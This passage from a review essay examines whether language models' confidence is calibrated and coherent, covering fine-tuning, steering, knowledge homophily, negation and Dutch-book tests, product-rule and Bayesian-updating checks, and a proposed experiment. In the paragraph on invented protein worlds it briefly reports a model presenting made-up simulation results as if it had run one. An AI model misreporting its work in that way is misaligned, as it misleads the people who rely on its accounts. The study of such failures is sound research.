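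Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler approach, but Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how easily it can fail. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria in advance, which prevents choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods.

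AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, so the project should have stopped under its registered rules. The filter had removed almost every low-confidence example, and the model learned to state 95% confidence for every question.

In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 of the model's first-token uncertainty. In a control run with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so the model had not merely learned a format. But it now stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%:

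| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The new percentages separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, but these figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, which is still far from calibrated. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own consistency, but they count right answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent but would still learn to state 5%. The training therefore taught the model something about where it tends to be wrong, as well as how to report its existing doubts.

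Fine-tuning can also make a model's wording better reflect its confidence. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3 8B to each of 200 SimpleQA questions, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and trained the model on sentences hedged to match. On NQ-Open, the AUROC of the model's default wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the other SimpleQA questions, which are harder than NQ-Open, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and ECE stayed above 0.75.

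### Repairs that leave the facts alone

Steering improves calibration without changing the model's weights. When Miao and Ungar used it to cut Mistral's calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033, the stored facts did not change, and any duplicate records or missing links remained. If poor calibration came from the lack of a well-organised graph, adjusting how the model reports its confidence should not have helped so much. Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because it changes weights, and in Cacioli's experiments it also changed some of the answers.

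The inference applies only to calibration, which even a table of success rates can achieve. The repairs also don't show where the useful information in the activations comes from. Part of it could come from comparing related facts, and a better read-out would pass that part on in the same way as information about how common a name is.

Methods that read confidence from a model's activations are least likely to help with errors that leave no trace there. Checking an answer against related facts might help in those cases. These methods also don't make a model coherent, because a probe that scores one answer at a time can still give a probability of 0.7 to each of two different cities being the capital of Texas.

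## Tests that link relations between facts to uncertainty

A calibration test scores each answer separately, so it can't show whether a model's confidence in one fact is linked to related facts. Studies that examine several facts together come closer to showing this. Some map what a model knows onto an existing knowledge graph, and others check whether its probabilities for related statements are consistent.

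### Knowledge in neighbouring entities

A model that knows a lot about Texas may also know a lot about Austin and Dallas. This would be an example of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes in a network to resemble each other. Sahu, Qi and colleagues looked for homophily in language models in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) and added a random baseline in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (2025).

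They turned each triple of a knowledge graph into a sentence, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas", and asked a model whether it was true. "True" scored 1 and "False" scored 0. An entity's knowledgeability, K, is the average score of all the triples that contain it. The homophily of an entity v, with a set of neighbours N(v), is

H(v) = 1 − (1 / |N(v)|) Σ |K(v) − K(u)|, over all neighbours u

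If Texas scores 0.8 and its three neighbours score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average difference is 0.13 and the homophily is 0.87.

The team tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five graphs. T-REx, WD50K and CoDEx-S cover general knowledge, PharmKG covers biomedicine, and MVPKG covers politics. The homophily of individual entities peaked at about 0.8. Most averages were above 0.74, the value for Citeseer, a standard example of a high-homophily network.

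A homophily of 0.8 means little by itself, because chance alone can produce it. If a model scored 1 on a random 90% of entities and 0 on the rest, two entities would differ 18% of the time and the average homophily would be 0.82. So the team also compared each entity with as many randomly chosen entities from the same graph as it had neighbours. Entities' scores were closer to those of their neighbours than to those of the random entities, and the difference was statistically significant.

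### Popularity and other explanations

The earlier paper also found that knowledgeability tends to rise with the number of neighbours an entity has. Sahu and colleagues suggest that such entities appear more often in training text. If famous entities are mostly connected to other famous entities, neighbours will have similar scores for that reason alone. In one part of T-REx, the model knew a cluster of countries well and a cluster of historical footballers and football events less well, as we would expect if the model knows popular entities better. The random baseline matches the number of neighbours but not how famous they are, so it can't rule out this explanation.

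The scoring method also makes neighbours' scores somewhat similar, because two neighbours always share at least one triple. Suppose every entity has two triples, and a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each triple right. The scores of two neighbours that share one triple then differ by 0.25 on average, while the scores of two unconnected entities differ by 0.375. Homophily is therefore 0.75 for neighbours and 0.625 for the random baseline, even though the model's knowledge has no organisation. The effect shrinks as entities get more triples, but scores in the earlier paper clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, as one would expect if many entities had only a few.

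A third problem is that every statement in the test was true. A model that answered "True" to everything would get a perfect score, and a model that leaned towards "True" on some topics would score higher on them even if it had learned no more about them. A better test would include false statements, leave out shared triples, and compare each neighbour with an unconnected entity of similar fame.

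Even a clear result would be weak evidence that a model stores a graph. Training text covers some topics much more thoroughly than others, so a model that stored each fact separately would also store more facts from some neighbourhoods than from others.

### Predicting what a model knows

Homophily could still help estimate confidence. Sahu and colleagues trained networks to predict an entity's knowledgeability, with and without information from its neighbours. Some networks also received a text embedding of the entity's name. The table gives the average prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1.

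| Graph | Neither | Neighbours | Text | Text and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| WD50K | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PharmKG | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MVPKG | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| CoDEx-S | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Without text or neighbour information, a network cannot distinguish one new entity from another, so it can do little better than predict an average. Adding information about neighbours reduced the network's error by 0.02 to 0.04 without the text and by 0.01 to 0.03 with it.

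The later paper used such predictions to find facts that a model doesn't know. When Sahu and colleagues chose triples at random, the model failed to recognise 54% of them. The figure was 57% when they chose triples using predictions based on text alone, and 61% when the predictions also used neighbours.

These gains are small, and popularity could also explain them. The results show that an outside observer can use neighbours to predict what a model knows. Neither paper measured the models' own confidence, so whether a model does this itself remains open. The prediction also concerns an entity as a whole so, like a familiarity signal, it can't reveal which of Karpathy's edges is missing.

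### What the rules of probability require

Coherence tests measure confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Dallas is in Texas" and 0.7 to "The capital of Texas is Austin". If the two statements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The two statements need not be independent, but the rules of probability still limit how likely it is that both are true. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the first statement is false in 20 and the second in 30. If the false cases don't overlap, at least one statement is false in 50 cases, so both are true in the other 50. If they overlap as much as possible, both are true in 70. A coherent model must therefore give the combination a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that gives it 0.75 or 0.45 is incoherent, regardless of which statements about Texas are true.

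Calibration doesn't guarantee this kind of agreement. For example, a model might be tested on ten statements, seven of them true. When asked for a percentage, it gives 70% for all ten. When asked to choose between "true" and "false", it assigns "true" a probability of 1 for the seven true statements and 0 for the three false ones. Both formats are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 0.3 on each true statement and 0.7 on each false one. A model that encodes a fact separately for different tasks could easily show this disagreement, and a calibration test on either format wouldn't detect it.

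### A statement and its negation

The simplest coherence test checks whether the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026) ran this test in *Beyond Calibration* on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and on Qwen3.8 27B, an open language model, with its reasoning switched off.

Each of their 160 items was a short text with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence could follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. The team asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. For Qwen, they measured both the probability of "yes" as the first token and the probability written in the model's answer.

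| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "No" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| "Yes" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average sum over the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low on average and its stated probabilities too high, so much of the incoherence depends on how the probabilities are obtained. Missing links between stored facts are also an unlikely cause, because each text contained the evidence for its label.

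Some models do much better. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly. But a model can pass without being useful. If it gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3, it would satisfy all the rules, even though its probabilities would not depend on the text.

### Bets that can't lose

A more thorough test is to look for a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's stated probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's next daily return, given its previous 60. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. Buying the first two bets for 0.7833 and selling the third for 0.8167 guarantees a gain of 0.0334, or 0.0111 per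 unit staked across the three bets.

The largest guaranteed profit is also the smallest amount by which the stated probabilities must shift to become coherent. Here, raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 is enough.

With one question per conversation, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 fell in between. The most coherent model was therefore off by 0.2 percentage points, and the least coherent by about 20. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

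The other experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Profits rose when the questions included events that linked two stocks or two days. Adding questions cannot lower the largest profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets in which some events added up exactly to another event were still less coherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. But a set with more logical constraints gives more chances to detect an inconsistency, so the links may not have made the model's answers worse.

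Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Telling the model that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts less coherent, and some remarks increased the profit about tenfold. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

### One conversation or several

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with questions about future political, economic and social events. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 groups of related questions. When the questions in a group were asked in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in a single conversation, Gemini broke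 the rules in 10% of the groups and Gemma in one.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack "a persistent common representation" to draw on across conversations. The models' incoherence could come from the way they make forecasts rather than from the lack of a single store of facts. No model has a stored record of tomorrow's stock return, so it has to work out a forecast each time, and small differences in the question can change how it does so. A model with a perfect graph of past facts could be incoherent in the same way.

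Within one conversation, seeing its earlier answers or the full list of events is enough for the model to make its numbers agree. As with steering, this improvement does not change the stored facts.

### Two-hop questions and paraphrases

Tests on recalled facts are more relevant to storage. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used two-hop questions to test whether a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters obeys the product rule:

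confidence(whole question) = confidence(first hop) × confidence(second hop, given the first)

The model's confidence was the share of its 16 sampled answers that agreed. The two sides differed by 0.26 on average. In 31% of cases, the model was less confident about the second hop, even when given the right answer to the first, than about the whole question. That seems irrational, because the second hop is only part of the task.

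The model's stated confidence was much closer to the product rule, with an average gap of 0.06. This is weak evidence that it follows the rule, because nearly all its ratings were close to 1, and so were their products. On another set of questions, where the samples often contained several different answers, the stated confidences in those answers added up to about 6 on average, when they should have added up to 1.

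The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is asked for the birth year of a film's director and wrongly identifies the director as someone famous, whose birth year it can recall. It will have high confidence in its answer. When given the name of the real, obscure director, it will have low confidence in the birth year. The model is wrong about the bridge entity, but its two confidences don't contradict each other. The same mistake can also produce a gap between the two sides of the product rule. A fairer test would supply the model's own answer for the bridge entity.

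Paraphrases avoid this problem, because two wordings of one question should always get the same confidence. For 1,500 facts with two wordings each, the model's confidence differed by 0.16 on average between the wordings. Chance explains part of this difference. If a model gives an answer half the time, the frequency of that answer will differ by about 0.14 on average between two batches of 16 samples. However, if chance were the main cause, sensitivity to wording would have shrunk when Matta and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, and across six models it did not.

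The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that calibration and coherence are unrelated. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.27 to 0.21 and its gap in the product rule from 0.24 to 0.14, but hardly changed its sensitivity to paraphrases (0.50 to 0.49). A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 70B fits the conclusion better. The version with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error (0.33 against 0.37), but its gap in the product rule was 15% larger and its AUROC was at chance, compared with 0.59 for the other version. These comparisons used only 200 questions per task.

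### Changing confidence in the light of evidence

Coherence also governs how confidence should change. Let c₁ and c₂ be two possible answers and x a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule requires that

log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

The left side is how much the model's odds change, and the right side is how much they should change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides in base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker says they like "social observers" and is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. If the model gives that remark ten times the probability when the speaker is a fan of Austen as when the speaker is a fan of Shakespeare, the remark should raise the model's odds on Austen tenfold.

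The two sides correlated at 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model and at 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested. Every model's probabilities shifted too little in response to evidence. In that Qwen model, evidence that should have raised the odds tenfold raised them only about threefold on average. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because noise in the estimated probabilities of the evidence flattens the relationship between the two sides.

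This test is more closely connected than most to how a model stores facts. The model goes from an author to a description to compute the right side, and from a description to an author to compute the left. A model that stores the two directions separately could easily give numbers that don't match. An earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and attributed this to the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues doubt this explanation because scores on their own measure, which also requires both directions, improved with model size. But writers like Austen appear in training text in both directions, so the models they tested may have learned each direction separately.

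*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a related requirement, the martingale property. A model's probability before it sees new evidence should equal the average of the probabilities it might hold afterwards. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 is coherent if it is equally likely to move to 0.4 or 0.8. If it is equally likely to stay at 0.6 or move to 0.8, it should already be at 0.7. The paper cites an earlier study in which language models violated this property on simple synthetic data.

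Models update their confidence much more accurately when they reason in writing. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein. They told models how hidden attributes were distributed in each class and how experimental results depended on those attributes. From this, the models had to work out how likely each result was for each class, then update their confidence in the classes. After a few experiments, five open models were far from the correct probabilities without written reasoning, but three of them were almost exactly right with it, and their occasional errors were slips in arithmetic. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported made-up results as if it had run one. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

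In these tests, the prompt supplied all the relevant relations, and the models needed time to apply them. When the relevant facts are only in the weights, a model has to retrieve them before it can reason about them, and it may not retrieve the ones that conflict with its answer.

### Graphs built outside the model

A developer can also build a graph outside the model to estimate confidence. Many such methods sample several answers, treat each as a node, and connect those that agree. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this amounts to counting the groups of answers. The graph Laplacian, which also appears in the theory of geometric memory, has one zero eigenvalue for each group. If a model answers "Austin" six times and "Houston" four times, the graph splits into two groups, which indicates some uncertainty.

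Like other consistency checks, the method can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. An edge in such a graph means that two answers agree and doesn't represent a relation such as "capital". So even if these methods beat simpler ones, that would not show that relations between facts improve confidence estimates. To show that the graph itself helps, a comparison would also have to give the simpler method the same number of samples.

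ArbitrageForecaster, a method from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), uses logical relations. It asks a model about related events, such as an event and its negation, and adjusts the probabilities to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. According to Andrews and Sarkar, the paper shows that these corrections can improve incoherent forecasts on average, whatever the outcome. The developer supplies the relations, so the improvement doesn't depend on how the model stores its facts.

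### Confidence in explicit knowledge-graph models

Knowledge-graph embedding models start from an explicit graph. They give each entity a vector and each relation a set of parameters, then compute a score for any triple. The matrices that Kim and colleagues found in their successful models score triples in a similar way. If relations were enough for calibration, knowledge-graph embedding models should be calibrated automatically.

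A knowledge graph contains only true triples, so developers who train a model on one usually create false triples, for example by replacing an entity such as Austin with a random one. The model learns to tell the true triples from the false ones. Its probabilities depend on how many false triples the developer chose to make, which is a reason to doubt that they are well calibrated.

Suppose the training data had one false triple for every true one, and the model learned to give a confidence of 0.9 to a certain kind of triple. The odds that such a triple is true are 9 to 1. Now suppose users ask the model to check candidates, only 1 in 100 of which is true. If the false candidates resemble those in training, the odds become 9 to 99, so only about 8% of the triples with a confidence of 0.9 are true, even though the model contains the same graph as before.

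### The missing experiment

The most direct test would vary how well a model's facts are connected, keep the facts the same, and measure the effect on the model's confidence. None of the studies above does this.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) takes a step in this direction by estimating the probability that a model's belief is "structured", given that the model answers correctly about a fact and its neighbours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a structured belief gets each neighbouring fact right 90% of the time, and a model with an unstructured one 50% of the time. If the answers are independent, five right answers multiply the odds of a structured belief by (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19. According to the paper, however, the exact probabilities cannot be observed. Fame could again explain the right answers instead, because a model can learn many facts about a famous entity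 without connecting them.

Kim and colleagues' invented families would be a good starting point for a direct test. All their models memorised the same facts, but only some could infer the missing ones, and under some settings this depended only on the random seed. Researchers could train many models with those settings and compare confidence between the models that can infer the missing facts and those that can't. Neither the training data nor the amount of weight decay could then explain a difference in confidence.

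Some facts about the families would need to be uncertain. For certain women, the training text could name one man as the husband in seven sentences and another man in three. The researchers would make the first man the true husband in 70% of these cases. The text would never say who fathered these women's children, but in every other family in this world, the father is the mother's husband. A model that connects its facts should therefore give a probability of 0.7 that the first man is the husband, and the same probability that he is the father.

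| If connected facts are | Confidence about the husband | Confidence about the father |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for calibration in general | Only connected models are calibrated | Only connected models are calibrated |
| Necessary only for inferred facts | Both groups are calibrated | Only connected models are calibrated |
| Irrelevant | Both groups are calibrated | No difference between the groups |

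Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts the result in the first column of the second row, because training on text directly rewards the model for assigning the husband a probability of 0.7. The theory makes no clear prediction about the father, because the training text contains no statements about fathers in these families. The researchers could also check coherence by comparing the two confidences within each model.

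Connected models might differ from the others in some other way that affects confidence. To rule this out, the researchers could disrupt the activations that link "husband" and "mother" to "father" in a connected model. If the model's confidence about fathers deteriorated while its confidence about husbands stayed at 0.7, the connection would be responsible.
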